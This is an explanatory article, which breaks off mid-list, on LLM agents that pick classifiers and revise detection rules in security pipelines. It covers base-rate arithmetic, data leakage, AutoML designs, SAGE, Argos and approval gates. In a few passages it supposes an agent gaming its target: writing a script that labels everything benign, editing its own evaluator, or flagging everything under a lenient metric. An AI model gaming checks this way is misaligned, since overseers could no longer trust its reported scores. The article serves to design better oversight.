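# LLM agents that choose classifiers and rewrite detection scripts in security pipelines: reliability and oversight

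## What a detection pipeline is and what an agent does in it

A detection pipeline is the chain of software and people that turns raw records of computer activity into a judgement about whether someone is attacking. Sensors collect network packets and log entries, programs sift them and raise alerts, and an analyst reads the alerts and decides what to do. Larger organisations usually run the chain from a security operations centre (SOC), a team that spots breaches and deals with them. The sifting programs need constant revision because attackers' methods and ordinary traffic both change.

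Agents now do part of that revision. An agent is a large language model that uses tools to run code, edit files and take other actions, then decides its next step from the results. Given labelled traffic and a target score, it can choose a classifier, write the detection code, run it, read the score and try again. How much to trust the final score depends on details of the pipeline that people have been getting wrong for decades.

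### One event, from packet to analyst

The programming language PHP has a built-in function, phpinfo, that prints a full listing of a server's configuration. If a page on a company's web server exposes this listing, a stranger can read it by requesting the page. Attackers look for such pages because the listing shows which software the server runs and with what settings.

A sensor on the network copies the packets of this exchange. The simplest thing to do with them is to apply a detection rule: a human-readable condition that raises an alert when data match it. Suricata, a widely used program for inspecting network traffic, works this way. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, a study of how people write Suricata rules, print two rules for exactly this event. The better one inspects the server's reply and fires if the word "phpinfo" comes within 20 bytes of the page's opening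 title tag. The weaker one inspects the request and fires if the address contains "/phpinfo.". These sound equivalent, but matching on the request sets off alerts for attempts that failed, and it misses pages that call the function under some other name. On the study's full set of test traffic the reply-based rule got a perfect F1 of 1.0 and the request-based rule 0.56. (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number; the formula comes below.)

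The same exchange can also go to a classifier, a trained model that assigns an input, such as a network flow or an email, to a class such as benign or malicious. Code first condenses the packets into a flow, a record of one conversation between two machines, and computes features such as its duration, the number of packets and the bytes sent each way. The classifier computes a score from these features, and a score that crosses a set threshold triggers an alert. A detection script is the code that reads security data and outputs alerts or labels, and it may train or call a classifier to do so. A classifier can flag an attack that nobody has written a rule for, if its features are similar enough to those of attacks in the training data, but it usually gives the analyst less information than a rule does.

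The alert then joins a queue, often in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers logs and alerts from across the organisation and can run its own rules on the logs. An analyst opens the alert, checks what else the same machine has been doing, and closes or escalates it.

Different people maintain different parts of the pipeline. Infrastructure staff keep the sensors running. Rules come from in-house engineers, vendors who sell them and volunteers who publish them. Teuwen and colleagues report that SOCs commonly tune outside rulesets by switching rules off and seldom rework a rule because of the false alarms it caused. Classifiers need experts to label new samples and someone to retrain the model on them.

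### Why detectors go stale

A detector fits the traffic of the period when it was built, and the mismatch that grows afterwards is called concept drift. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, attribute drift in network traffic to changing user behaviour, service updates and new attack strategies. They add that even a subtle shift in benign traffic can sharply increase false alarms. A new backup tool might be enough to cause this, even with no attacker involved.

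Drift can also go unnoticed. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained Android malware classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later years. LightGBM, a popular tree-based classifier, had an F1 of 97.5% on unseen apps from the same two years. It averaged 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on those from 2018 to 2025, with wide swings from year to year. The loss came from missed malware. The share of malicious apps that got through rose from under 2% to 64%, but the false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so a team that judged the detector by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

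According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their work to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results and modify the code until nothing detects it. Agents now run the same cycle of editing and testing for the defence. Defenders usually respond more slowly, by having experts periodically label a batch of new samples and then retraining the classifier.

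Detection rules also become outdated. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, tracked 6,859 rules through the version histories of two public collections, Sigma and Splunk Security Content. About 56% had their detection logic changed at least once, and the median time to the first change was 60 days in one collection and 148 in the other. One Splunk rule detects when remote-management processes launch PowerShell, the Windows command shell. It went unchanged for ten quarters, until someone added an exception for a software-deployment tool that kept triggering it. Later edits excluded other harmless cases. Judging by intent labels that a language model assigned and people spot-checked, between a quarter and a third of rules alternated between changes meant to catch more and changes meant to reduce alerts. A person or agent revising a rule may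 therefore never reach a final version.

### Training, validation and held-out data

Developers who build a classifier need separate sets of labelled data for three purposes. They fit the model on the training set, choose among candidate detectors on the validation set, and use the held-out test set only for the final measurement. Once a developer has used test results to pick a feature or move a threshold, the test set has become a second validation set.

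*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends splitting off the test data early and storing it separately until the end. It reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found data snooping, meaning training with information that would not be available in practice, at least partly present in 73% of them. One common and subtle mistake is to compute word weights over the whole dataset before dividing it, which lets the test examples influence the features. Another is to ignore dates and train on samples newer than those in the test set. The Android result suggests how much such mistakes can inflate scores, which were 97.5% on apps from the training years and less than 60% on apps from a few years later.

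### Accuracy when attacks are rare

Every alert or silence is one of four things. A true positive (TP) is an attack that raised an alert, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that did not. A false positive (FP) is a benign item that raised an alert, and a true negative (TN) is a benign item that passed in silence. The usual measures follow from the counts:

- Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks: $TP/(TP+FP)$.
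- Recall, also called the detection rate, the share of real attacks that raise an alert: $TP/(TP+FN)$.
- False-positive rate, the share of benign items that wrongly raise an alert: $FP/(FP+TN)$.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$.
- Accuracy, the share of all items with the right label: $(TP+TN)$ divided by the total.

On a network with 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 99 of the malicious flows. It also raises an alert on 1% of the 999,900 benign flows, which is 9,999 false alarms. Analysts get 10,098 alerts a day, and about 1% of them are real.

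| Detector | Alerts per day | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 10,098 | 1.0% | 99% | 1.9% | 99.00% |
| 70% recall, 0.01% false-positive rate | 170 | 41% | 70% | 52% | 99.987% |
| Never raises an alert | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% | 99.99% |

The detector that never fires has the best accuracy of the three. It makes 100 mistakes a day, fewer than the 130 made by the detector in the middle row, which a SOC could use.

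*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a small site with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that flagged every intrusion record would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

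Accuracy also falls too little when a detector gets worse. Arp and colleagues tested an Android malware classifier on two datasets that shared the same benign apps from Google's store. The malware came from Chinese app markets in the first dataset and from Google's store in the second. Accuracy fell from 99.4% on the first to 98.0% on the second, while recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. The address of Google's store was among the five strongest signs of a benign app, so the classifier had partly learned where an app came from.

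On the traffic above, an agent given an instruction such as "stop at 99.9% accuracy" could meet the target without breaking any rule by writing a one-line script that labels everything benign. Weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size, hardly helps here, because that script scores 99.985% and the usable detector scores 99.989%. A sensible target specifies precision and recall for the malicious class.

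The test data also has to be specified, because precision depends on how much of it is malicious. The LAMDA dataset was designed to have equal numbers of malicious and benign apps for each year, which is reasonable for training. On a test set with that balance, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has 99% precision, but in the live traffic described above the same detector has 1% precision. *Decision-forest voting scheme for classification of rare classes in network intrusion detection* (2021) concludes that test data must keep all the benign records the classifier would encounter in production. If that is impractical, someone has to at least recompute precision using the real attack rate, which the agent may not know.

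### The revision loop

The cycle in which an agent writes or edits a detector, runs it, reads the score or errors and edits again is a revision loop. In its general form it goes like this:

1. The agent profiles the data. It runs code that counts rows, features, missing values and examples of each class. This is where 100 attacks among a million flows ought to attract attention.
2. It picks a model, or a short list of models, or decides that a rule will do.
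3. It writes the detection script, including the code that prepares the features and sets the threshold.
4. It runs the script.
5. It reads what comes back: an error message, or a score from the evaluator, which is the code or model that computes the score the agent sees.
6. It edits. After an error the edit is a repair; after a low score it may be a different threshold, a new feature or another model altogether.
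7. It stops when the score reaches the target score, when the budget of attempts runs out, or when it judges that further edits won't help.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in general with a similar eight-stage loop, from perceiving the task to reflecting on the result, and notes that many systems skip some stages. It also finds that security research on agents concentrates on tasks with immediate feedback. Detection is one of those tasks, since a detector can be scored on a labelled dataset after every run.

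Quick feedback can mislead people when they revise detection rules. Teuwen and colleagues had 60 participants, most of them master's students in security, write Suricata rules against a few visible tests, with unlimited attempts. Hidden tests then measured the same rules on newer and rarer variants. In the phpinfo exercise, the rules averaged a recall of only 0.51 across all the tests, although participants seldom left an exercise before passing the visible ones. About half never tried to improve a rule that had passed, and those who tried mostly failed. Three SOC professionals had only slightly higher recall than the other participants, 0.65 against 0.59 over all exercises. Even a conscientious person has little basis for improving a rule without seeing the hidden failures. An agent can make far more attempts than a student in a two-hour workshop, and choosing the best of many attempts on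 the same validation data is enough to inflate the score.

Designs differ in how much of the loop they leave to the agent. *An LLM-Assisted AutoML Framework for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* (Yang, 2026) leaves very little. The language model receives only summary counts of the training data and returns a structured list of settings that specify how to rebalance rare classes, how aggressively to prune features and which region of model settings to search. Fixed code rejects anything outside set bounds, trains the candidates and compares them by cross-validation, in which each part of the training data serves in turn as the validation set. The process ends with one measurement on held-out data. The language model never receives a score, so strictly speaking a conventional optimiser runs the loop and the language model only sets where it searches.

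At the other end, an agent writes the whole script, including the code that splits the data and scores the results. It can then make the mistakes that Arp and colleagues found in published papers, with no fixed code to prevent them. Rule-writing agents fall somewhere between. *GRIDAI* (2025) describes several agents that work out how a new attack sample relates to the existing rules, then write a new rule or repair an old one, and store a representative attack sample with each rule. Later repairs can be checked against these samples, but only for attacks the system has already seen.

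Even when the agent can change any of the code, it normally takes the target and the labelled data as given. People supply both, and judging by the arithmetic above, a careless choice of either probably does more damage than a poor choice of model.

### Building a detector or labelling live traffic

In all of these designs, the agent works offline. It produces a classifier, rule or script, which then runs without the agent. An agent can also sit in the live pipeline and label the traffic itself.

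In 2024, Li and colleagues presented *IDS-Agent* as the first agent for intrusion detection. For each piece of traffic from a network of connected devices, its language model chose a sequence of actions: extract and prepare the data, call one or more classifiers, look up documents and earlier sessions, and combine the results into a verdict with an explanation. Its F1 was 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another, and it detected 61% of attacks of types that were new to it. These results came from 2024 language models, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

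A million flows a day is nearly twelve a second. A live agent has to reason about each flow it labels, whereas a script written offline needs almost no computation per flow. A live agent can mislabel one flow and get the next right. If an offline agent puts a bad threshold into a script, the script applies it to every flow until someone notices, but a reviewer can read and test the script before it touches live traffic. Yang's design is wholly offline, so the language model never inspects live traffic, and a conventional classifier produces the labels.

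Some systems do both. In *MA-IDS* (2026), one agent classifies flows as they arrive and consults a library of past errors. Another works offline, compares each misclassified flow with its correct label, and writes a rule for the library from the difference. The offline agent revises text that steers a language model, and a reviewer who reads a new rule can't be sure how the live agent will apply it.

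### How much autonomy defensive agents get

Shahriar and colleagues surveyed published systems and graded them on four levels of autonomy. Level 0 systems only recommend, and Level 1 systems assist a human operator. Level 2 systems carry out parts of a workflow but need approval at critical points, and Level 3 systems work from end to end with little or no human involvement. Of 47 systems built for attack, 39 were at Level 3. Of 35 built for defence, only 5 were at Level 3, with 10 at Level 2, 15 at Level 1 and 5 at Level 0. Shahriar and colleagues also report that 85.7% of defensive systems keep an approval gate, but they get this figure by counting all 30 systems below Level 3 as having one.

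The survey attributes the gap largely to acceptable risk. An attacking agent can fail in a sandbox without consequence, but a defensive agent that wrongly quarantines a machine interrupts somebody's work. That explanation seems right, but the counts describe designs in research papers, and a company may deploy the same design with more or less supervision than its designers intended.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale. At the highest level, an agent plans, acts and learns continuously, which the survey describes as "very high risk; hard to audit". A revision loop is difficult to place on either scale. An agent could write, run and rescore forty versions of a detection script overnight, unsupervised, and the system would still count as Level 2 for Shahriar and colleagues if a person had to approve the last version before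 release. That person would see only the last script and its score unless someone had kept a record of the other thirty-nine.

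## Choosing a classifier and rewriting a script: two designs compared

A record of discarded versions matters most when a language model writes the detection code. In Yang's framework, the model only fills in a form, and conventional software builds the classifier. In Argos, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, agents write detection rules as Python functions, run them, and rewrite them when the score falls. Argos detects operational problems, such as a stalled job in a data centre, rather than intruders, so its results are weak evidence about catching intruders. Its checks on generated code would still suit a security pipeline.

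### How AutoML searches for a classifier

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that takes over the trial and error of building a classifier. It prepares the data, selects features, picks an algorithm and tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings that a developer would otherwise fix before training, such as the number of trees in a model or how deep each may grow. Different algorithms have different hyperparameters, so AutoML tools often search over both together. The usual name for this is combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH. In plainer notation than Yang's, the search looks for:

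$$(a^*,\lambda^*)=\arg\max_{a,\,\lambda}\ \frac{s_1(a,\lambda)+s_2(a,\lambda)+\dots+s_K(a,\lambda)}{K}$$

Here $a$ is one of the allowed algorithms, $\lambda$ is an allowed setting of its hyperparameters, and $K$ is the number of parts, or folds, in the cross-validation. Each $s_k$ is the weighted F1 on fold $k$ after training on the other folds. The candidate with the highest average is chosen.

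Trying every combination of settings would take far too long, so Yang uses the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) to choose which to try next. After a few trials, TPE sorts them into good and poor ones and estimates how densely each group fills each region of the settings. It then tends to pick new settings from regions where good trials are common relative to poor ones. TPE works better with more trials, and ten trials split among three algorithms give it only about three per algorithm, which is very little to learn from.

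### What the language model decides

Yang's program first sets aside a fifth of the labelled flows as the test set. It then computes a profile of the rest: the number of flows, the number of features, how many features are numeric or categorical, and the number of flows in each class. The profile contains no traffic or feature names, so the language model can't use what it knows about the meaning of particular features.

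The language model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that runs on the same machine as the experiments. It returns a policy in JSON, a structured text format, with settings for rebalancing, feature selection and search. These settings include how similar two features may be before one is removed, which algorithms to try and for how many trials.

The limit on rebalancing shows how specific these settings are. If class $j$ has $c_j$ examples, the program adds examples until the class reaches

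$$t_j=\min\left(t_q,\lfloor r_{\max}c_j\rfloor\right)$$

where $t_q$ is a common target based on the sizes of all the classes and $r_{\max}$ is a growth cap from the language model. With a cap of 6, a class of 29 flows could grow to 174 at most, however large the other classes are.

Fixed code then checks the policy. It accepts four rebalancing options and three algorithms, clips numbers to preset bounds, and replaces missing or invalid values with defaults. The search always uses LightGBM, whatever algorithm the language model proposes, with a compact range of hyperparameters that Yang chose in advance. The language model's own ranges can only narrow that range. In the reported experiments, the language model's answers took 5 to 7 seconds each and were all valid JSON.

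The search uses 12,000 flows from the training data and three folds. Within each fold, the program fits its scaling, rebalancing and feature selection on the training part only, which avoids the data snooping that Arp and colleagues found in many published papers. After ten trials, it retrains the best pipeline on all the training data and scores it once on the held-out set.

### The gain, counted in flows

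Yang tested the framework on subsets of two public datasets, CICIDS2017 (general network traffic) and IoTID20 (traffic from connected devices). The error counts below were calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Method | CICIDS2017: weighted F1 | Errors in 5,360 flows | Search time | IoTID20: weighted F1 | Errors in 12,516 flows | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random forest | 99.569% | 23 | 2 s | 99.075% | 116 | 2 s |
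| Conventional AutoML, 10 trials | 99.532% | 25 | 37 s | 98.844% | 146 | 30 s |
| Conventional AutoML, 30 trials | 99.624% | 20 | 128 s | 99.170% | 104 | 72 s |
| With language model, 10 trials | 99.680% | 17 | 47 s | 99.186% | 102 | 36 s |

The framework has the best score on both datasets. It cuts optimizer time by 63.7% on one and 49.9% on the other compared with the 30-trial search. When both run ten trials, it is slower than conventional AutoML, so the time saving comes from running fewer trials.

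The differences are small when counted in flows. Compared with 30 trials of conventional AutoML, the framework classifies three more flows correctly on one dataset and two more on the other. Compared with ten trials, it gets 8 and 44 more right, respectively, and the difference of eight could easily be luck. The difference of 44 is too large to be explained by which flows happened to land in the test set, but Yang ran each search with a single random seed, and a different seed might have improved or worsened either method's results over ten trials.

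The ten-trial baseline was also weak. A plain random forest, which took about two seconds to run, beat it on both datasets. Much of the advantage at equal trials may be due to ten trials being too few to search well across three algorithms.

### Language model or narrower search?

To find out which parts of the policy mattered, Yang added each of the language model's choices separately to conventional ten-trial AutoML. The rebalancing settings left the errors at 25 and 146. Feature selection alone reduced them to 23 and 142, and the search settings alone reduced them to 21 and 106. All three together gave the final 17 and 102.

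On IoTID20, the search settings alone account for 40 of the 44 errors that the full framework avoids. But that variant both added the language model's hyperparameter ranges and restricted the search to LightGBM within the range that Yang had fixed in code. Running ten trials of LightGBM in the fixed range without a language model would help separate these effects, but this experiment is missing. Until then, the most likely explanation is that most of the IoTID20 gain came from the narrower search, which a person had designed. On CICIDS2017, the differences are too small to support any conclusion.

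The evidence for the feature selection is better. On IoTID20, the language model's settings led to a classifier that used 19 features and made slightly fewer errors than the one from conventional AutoML, which used 59. The smaller feature set makes the classifier easier to inspect, though a person could probably have got a similar result by asking for fewer features.

### What 99.7% means on these benchmarks

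On Yang's CICIDS2017 test set, a plain random forest misclassifies only 23 of 5,360 flows, which leaves little room to show that one method is better than another. The rarest attacks also barely affect the score. The set has 7 flows of infiltration, in which an attacker works from inside the network. A classifier that missed all seven would lose only about 0.13 percentage points of weighted F1, nearly as much as the framework's whole advantage over ten-trial AutoML (0.149 points). Yang reports only weighted averages, so a reader can't tell how the classifier did on those seven flows.

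CICIDS2017, which holds five days of traffic from a test network, also has many known errors. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, by Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, showed that the original release built flows wrongly and mislabelled some of them. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) also reports duplicated packets, incoherent timestamps and outdated attack tools. Some of the errors came from the program that turned packets into flows. According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), it cut connections off at the wrong point and miscalculated features. Liu, Engelen and colleagues followed with a broader review, *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), and an improved release that later researchers can use.

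In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) started from that release, counted failed attack attempts as benign, and removed duplicate flows and flows with contradictory labels. Only 104 web-attack flows and 736 botnet flows remained. Yang's subset is much smaller overall but has 2,180 web-attack flows and 1,966 botnet flows, so it can't have come from data cleaned this way. Many of its web attacks are presumably copies, failed attempts or labelling errors.

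Another weakness is that Yang split the flows into training and test sets at random, keeping the class proportions the same in both. An attack tool can send thousands of nearly identical flows within minutes, and a random split puts some of them in each set. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, finds random splitting throughout that field and warns that it can raise F1 substantially. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends splitting by time instead.

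The effect of the train/test split varies a lot. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested LightGBM on traffic from connected devices. Recall on attacks was 93.7% when flows from the same recording could appear in both training and test data, and 79.7% when they could not. Zaro found only a slight effect on tree-based classifiers on the corrected CICIDS2017. Training on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and testing on the rest lowered the detection rate of XGBoost, a close relative of LightGBM, from almost 100% to 99.8% and raised false positives from 1.0% to 1.4%. This is a mild test, since the later flows come from the same five days as the earlier ones and often from the same attack.

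A harder test in the same study produced much worse results. Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from training, such as all the botnet traffic, and measured how much of it the classifier then caught. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, a random forest caught an average of 76.2% across the six families, XGBoost 40.2%, and two neural networks about a quarter. All four had scored above 99.9% on families they had seen in training. A weighted F1 of 99.68% on a random split therefore gives almost no information about how well a classifier catches new kinds of attack.

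The IoTID20 classifier's three most important features include the source port and the destination address. In a laboratory network where attacks hit only a few machines, the address alone can nearly determine the label, but it would be meaningless on another network. Zaro dropped such fields before training, and *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* shows how well they can predict the label: with timestamps among the features, LightGBM reached a recall of 99.9% even when no recording appeared in both the training and test sets. Yang used the held-out set only once, which keeps repeated selection from inflating the score but doesn't solve this problem, because the held-out flows contain the same link between address and label.

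### A successor that also counts speed and size

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Objective AutoML Framework for Efficient Network Intrusion Detection* (Barzegar, El-Khatib and Yang, November 2026) extends Yang's design to small devices, where a slow or large classifier is useless. The search now optimizes for a high weighted F1, a short prediction time (measured at the 99th percentile, so that slow cases count) and a small file. A genetic algorithm keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three. A fixed formula then picks one of these, with 95% of the weight on F1.

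The paper gives one of the language model's policies, which called for synthetic examples of rare classes in CICIDS2017 with a growth cap of 6, at most 60 of the 77 features, and between 50 and 180 trees. The final classifier used 24 features. Over 50 trials, such limits cut search time by 37.6% on CICIDS2017, 34.0% on IoTID20 and 70.5% on a dataset from electric-vehicle chargers, partly because models with fewer trees train faster. Over ten trials on CICIDS2017, however, the limited search was 13.4% slower than the search without limits.

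Barzegar and colleagues report that the new framework had the highest F1 on all three datasets, but on IoTID20 it scored 99.778% and plain LightGBM scored 99.767%, a difference of one or two flows. In September's paper, plain LightGBM scored 98.787% on an IoTID20 subset of the same size. Changes in set-up between the two papers, including a new random seed, moved the baseline by almost a full percentage point, nearly three times the improvement that Yang credited to the language model with equal numbers of trials.

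Some of the comparisons may also mix results from different experiments. The November paper lists the September framework's F1 on CICIDS2017 as 99.680%, the same figure as in the September paper, although its test set has 566,149 flows and September's had 5,360. Barzegar and colleagues say they reran the baselines on identical data, but a match to the third decimal on a test set about a hundred times larger makes it more likely that the figure was taken from the earlier paper.

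### Letting the language model write the training code

A JSON policy can only express choices its designer thought of. It can't define a new feature, for example. Two other systems from 2026 let the language model write code, but they differ greatly in how much they check it.

In *AutoDP-LLM* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes the code that prepares data for an intrusion classifier, following a plan that fixed code generates from the training data. Before the code runs on the real dataset, a validator inspects its structure and runs it on small artificial examples in a restricted process. Among other things, the validator checks that the code learns only from training data, handles categories it has never seen, and gives the same output when run twice. If the code fails, the language model receives an error report and must rewrite the whole program, up to two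 more times. The language model never has access to the test labels, and each classifier is evaluated on the test data once per generated pipeline.

*SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. It builds classifiers for fraud in payments and telephone accounts, where positives are rare, as in intrusion detection. One agent profiles the dataset. Another picks an algorithm and writes a complete training script in five blocks: loading, preprocessing, feature engineering, training and metric calculation. A third agent then revises the script for up to 20 rounds. In each round, one call to the language model diagnoses what is wrong with the current script, and a separate call edits the code accordingly.

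The loop tries to raise a composite score on the validation set:

$$R=\left(0.40\,F_1+0.30\,\text{AUPRC}+0.20\,\text{R@FPR}_{10^{-4}}+0.10\,\text{Recall}\right)\cdot W_{\text{recall}}\cdot W_{\text{precision}}+B$$

AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. R@FPR is the recall when only one legitimate item in 10,000 raises a false alarm. The two $W$ factors shrink the score if recall or precision falls too low, and $B$ is a small bonus for beating the first script. This score is a much better target than accuracy or weighted F1, because a script that labels everything legitimate would score close to zero on it.

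In one run on e-commerce data, the first script had a precision of only 0.34. According to the diagnosis, the cause was a heavy weight on fraud cases combined with a low decision threshold, and the script also left out several informative columns. After an edit corrected these problems, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The next edit raised F1 to 0.77 but lowered recall to 0.72, below the required 0.75, so the composite score fell and SAGE kept the earlier version. The profiling agent had set that recall minimum itself after reading the dataset. A bank would probably want a person to decide how much missed fraud is acceptable.

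On this dataset, the revision loop raised SAGE's average F1 on test data from 0.50 to 0.78. That gain is far larger than any from the language model in Yang's experiments, partly because the data left so much room for improvement. Three human data scientists did about as well as SAGE on four of the five datasets, where SAGE's F1 was at most 0.01 higher.

On the fifth dataset, a simulated log of mobile payments, SAGE scored 0.997 and the humans scored 0.877. SAGE may have made a real discovery or found a quirk of the simulator. A random search using SAGE's algorithm and features scored only 0.16, a gap that is hard to explain by hyperparameters alone. Either the random search was faulty, or SAGE's later edits added features that the search lacked.

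Chen and colleagues, like Yang, kept the test data out of the search, and they averaged over five random seeds where Yang used one. But they split transactions at random, even though they note that fraudsters keep changing their methods. The language model also wrote the code that computes the score. A mistake in the metric block would misdirect every later round, and an agent that can edit its own evaluator could raise the score without improving the classifier.

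### Argos: Python rules for cloud metrics

*ARGOS* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) opens with a training job on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) that hung at 17:20 because of a network problem. The GPUs stayed at full load while they waited, so the usage graphs looked healthy and nobody stopped the job until 17:50. A rule such as "all GPUs at 100% for over 15 minutes" can catch the next such case, but somebody has to think of it and tune it for each metric. Argos is meant to write such rules from past readings with labelled faults.

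Language models wrote poor detection rules on their own. Gu and colleagues had them write 50 rules for each metric in KPI, a public dataset from five internet companies. Of these rules, 4.8% had syntax errors. Those that ran had a mean F1 of 0.129, against 0.819 for the best deep-learning method. A check that only tested whether the code runs would have passed about 95% of the rules, most of them nearly useless. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would presumably write better rules, but the same check would still miss the bad ones.

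Argos divides the revision loop among three agents:

1. The Detection Agent receives a stretch of labelled readings and writes a Python function that marks each reading as normal or abnormal. It has to describe each rule in a comment before coding it.
2. The Repair Agent runs the function on dummy data. If the function crashes, the agent gets the error message and fixes the code, and repeats this until it runs.
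3. The Review Agent scores the function on validation data. If the score is lower than in the previous round, the agent sees what changed in the code, along with examples that only the old version labelled correctly, and tries again. If nothing helps, it can restore the old version.

The third step is a no-regression check, which keeps the validation score from falling from one round to the next. With the Repair and Review Agents switched on, no syntax errors remained. Average F1 on test data rose 3.8-fold on KPI, 11.3-fold on a dataset from Yahoo and 1.2-fold on Microsoft's internal data.

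Argos also writes five candidates per round and keeps the one with the best validation score. On KPI, eight rounds with five candidates gave a higher F1 on the training data than 40 rounds with one (0.736 against 0.682). But picking the best of so many candidates inflates the validation score.

The check covers only the validation data. On test data, the finished rules did worse than the best existing detector on 3 of KPI's 19 metrics and on 2 of Yahoo's 4 groups. In the worst case, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An operations team would not accept that from an upgrade, so Argos keeps the old detector and writes two sets of rules to correct its output. It writes one set from faults the old detector missed, and these rules can only change "normal" to "abnormal". It writes the other from the old detector's false alarms, and these rules can only change "abnormal" to "normal". With the detector and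 both sets of rules combined, no metric in any of the three datasets did worse than before.

Gu and colleagues overstate this by calling it an accuracy guarantee. It held on their test data, but a rule that cancels false alarms can also cancel a real one. On KPI, the cancelling rules alone raised precision from 0.887 to 0.997, while recall fell from 0.789 to 0.785. That is an excellent tradeoff for detecting faulty hardware. In a security pipeline, however, an attacker may look for behaviour that triggers a cancelling rule, so a cautious team might deploy only the rules that add alerts. On Microsoft's internal data, those rules alone reached the same F1 as the full system.

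| Dataset | Best existing detector, F1 | Argos, F1 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPI | 0.819 | 0.897 | 9.5% |
| Yahoo | 0.773 | 0.810 | 4.8% |
| Microsoft internal | 0.724 | 0.929 | 28.3% |

These figures are somewhat flattering, because Gu and colleagues trained the rules five times for each metric and report the best result. The figures also depend on the scoring method, since a fault usually spans many readings and a detector may flag only a few of them. Gu and colleagues score one short series of predictions by four methods from earlier research and get F1 scores of 0.36, 0.57, 0.80 and 1.00. They evaluate Argos with the method that gives 0.57, which counts a fault as found if any reading in it raises an alert and counts every reading flagged in error as a separate mistake. The most lenient method ignores false alarms, so an agent could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

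An engineer can read the finished rules, which is an advantage over a neural network. One rule, for a KPI metric, raises an alert when the value jumps by more than 4,000 between readings, or stays below 2,000 or above 15,000 for ten readings in a row. This rule found one of two faults that the old detector had missed. An engineer can also see that if ordinary traffic doubles, the limit of 15,000 may set off constant alarms.

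### What each design rules out

| Design | What the language model produces | What fixed code prevents | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | A short list of settings, once | Unknown algorithms, settings out of bounds, any influence on scoring | The labels, the split and the features |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Code that prepares the data | Code that fails the validator's tests, access to test labels | That the tests cover the odd cases in real data |
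| Chen and colleagues | A whole training script, revised up to 20 times | Changes to the order of the five blocks | The metric code, the split and the recall requirement |
| Gu and colleagues | Python rules, revised over many rounds | Code that crashes on dummy data, a lower validation score | The labels, and that future data will resemble the validation data |

Argos's prompt tells the Detection Agent not to copy labels into its code or hard-code the positions of faults, but the prompt can't enforce this. A rule that broke the instruction could score well on the readings used to write it and then fail on new ones, so the protection comes from testing on separate data. In Yang's design, the language model never sees a labelled flow, so it has no labels to copy. A reviewer can also read the entire policy before training starts, while an equally thorough review is hard when an agent has rewritten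 a script 20 times.

A language model that only chooses a classifier can't help much. It can't propose the kind of new feature that improved the fraud detector, or detect that a destination address reveals the label. This limitation doesn't show on benchmarks as saturated as CICIDS2017, where there is hardly any room for improvement.

A team could combine the approaches, letting an agent rewrite the features and the model freely while keeping the data split, the scoring and the minimum recall in code it can't edit. Adding Argos's merging step would limit the damage from a bad rule, particularly if new rules could only add alerts. None of this would have stopped the IoTID20 classifier from relying on destination addresses, so someone who knows the network would still need to read the list of features.

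## Writing rules for email and network traffic

Argos had past faults with labels to learn from. Someone writing a rule against an intruder often has one malicious email or one recording of an attack, and the attacker is free to change the next one. Running the rule can still reveal a good deal about it. There are four useful checks, from easiest to hardest:

1. The rule parses, so the detection engine loads it without an error.
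2. The rule fires on the known attack.
3. The rule stays silent on benign traffic.
4. The rule catches an unseen variant of the attack.

An agent with the detection engine, a sample of the attack and a store of ordinary traffic can test as often as needed whether a rule parses, detects the attack and ignores ordinary traffic. Testing whether the rule also catches variants requires attacks that the agent did not use while writing it, and there may be none when an attack first appears.

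### From one email to a rule

Sublime Security, an email security company, has an agent called ADÉ (autonomous detection engineer) that writes rules in the company's Message Query Language, or MQL. An MQL rule is a logical condition on a message, for example that an attachment contains a script and the sender has never written before. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, describe how their company's agent works:

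1. ADÉ receives one malicious email and examines its headers, text, links, attachments and sender.
2. It searches Sublime's existing rules for ones aimed at similar attacks.
3. It drafts rules. A validator checks the syntax and returns any errors.
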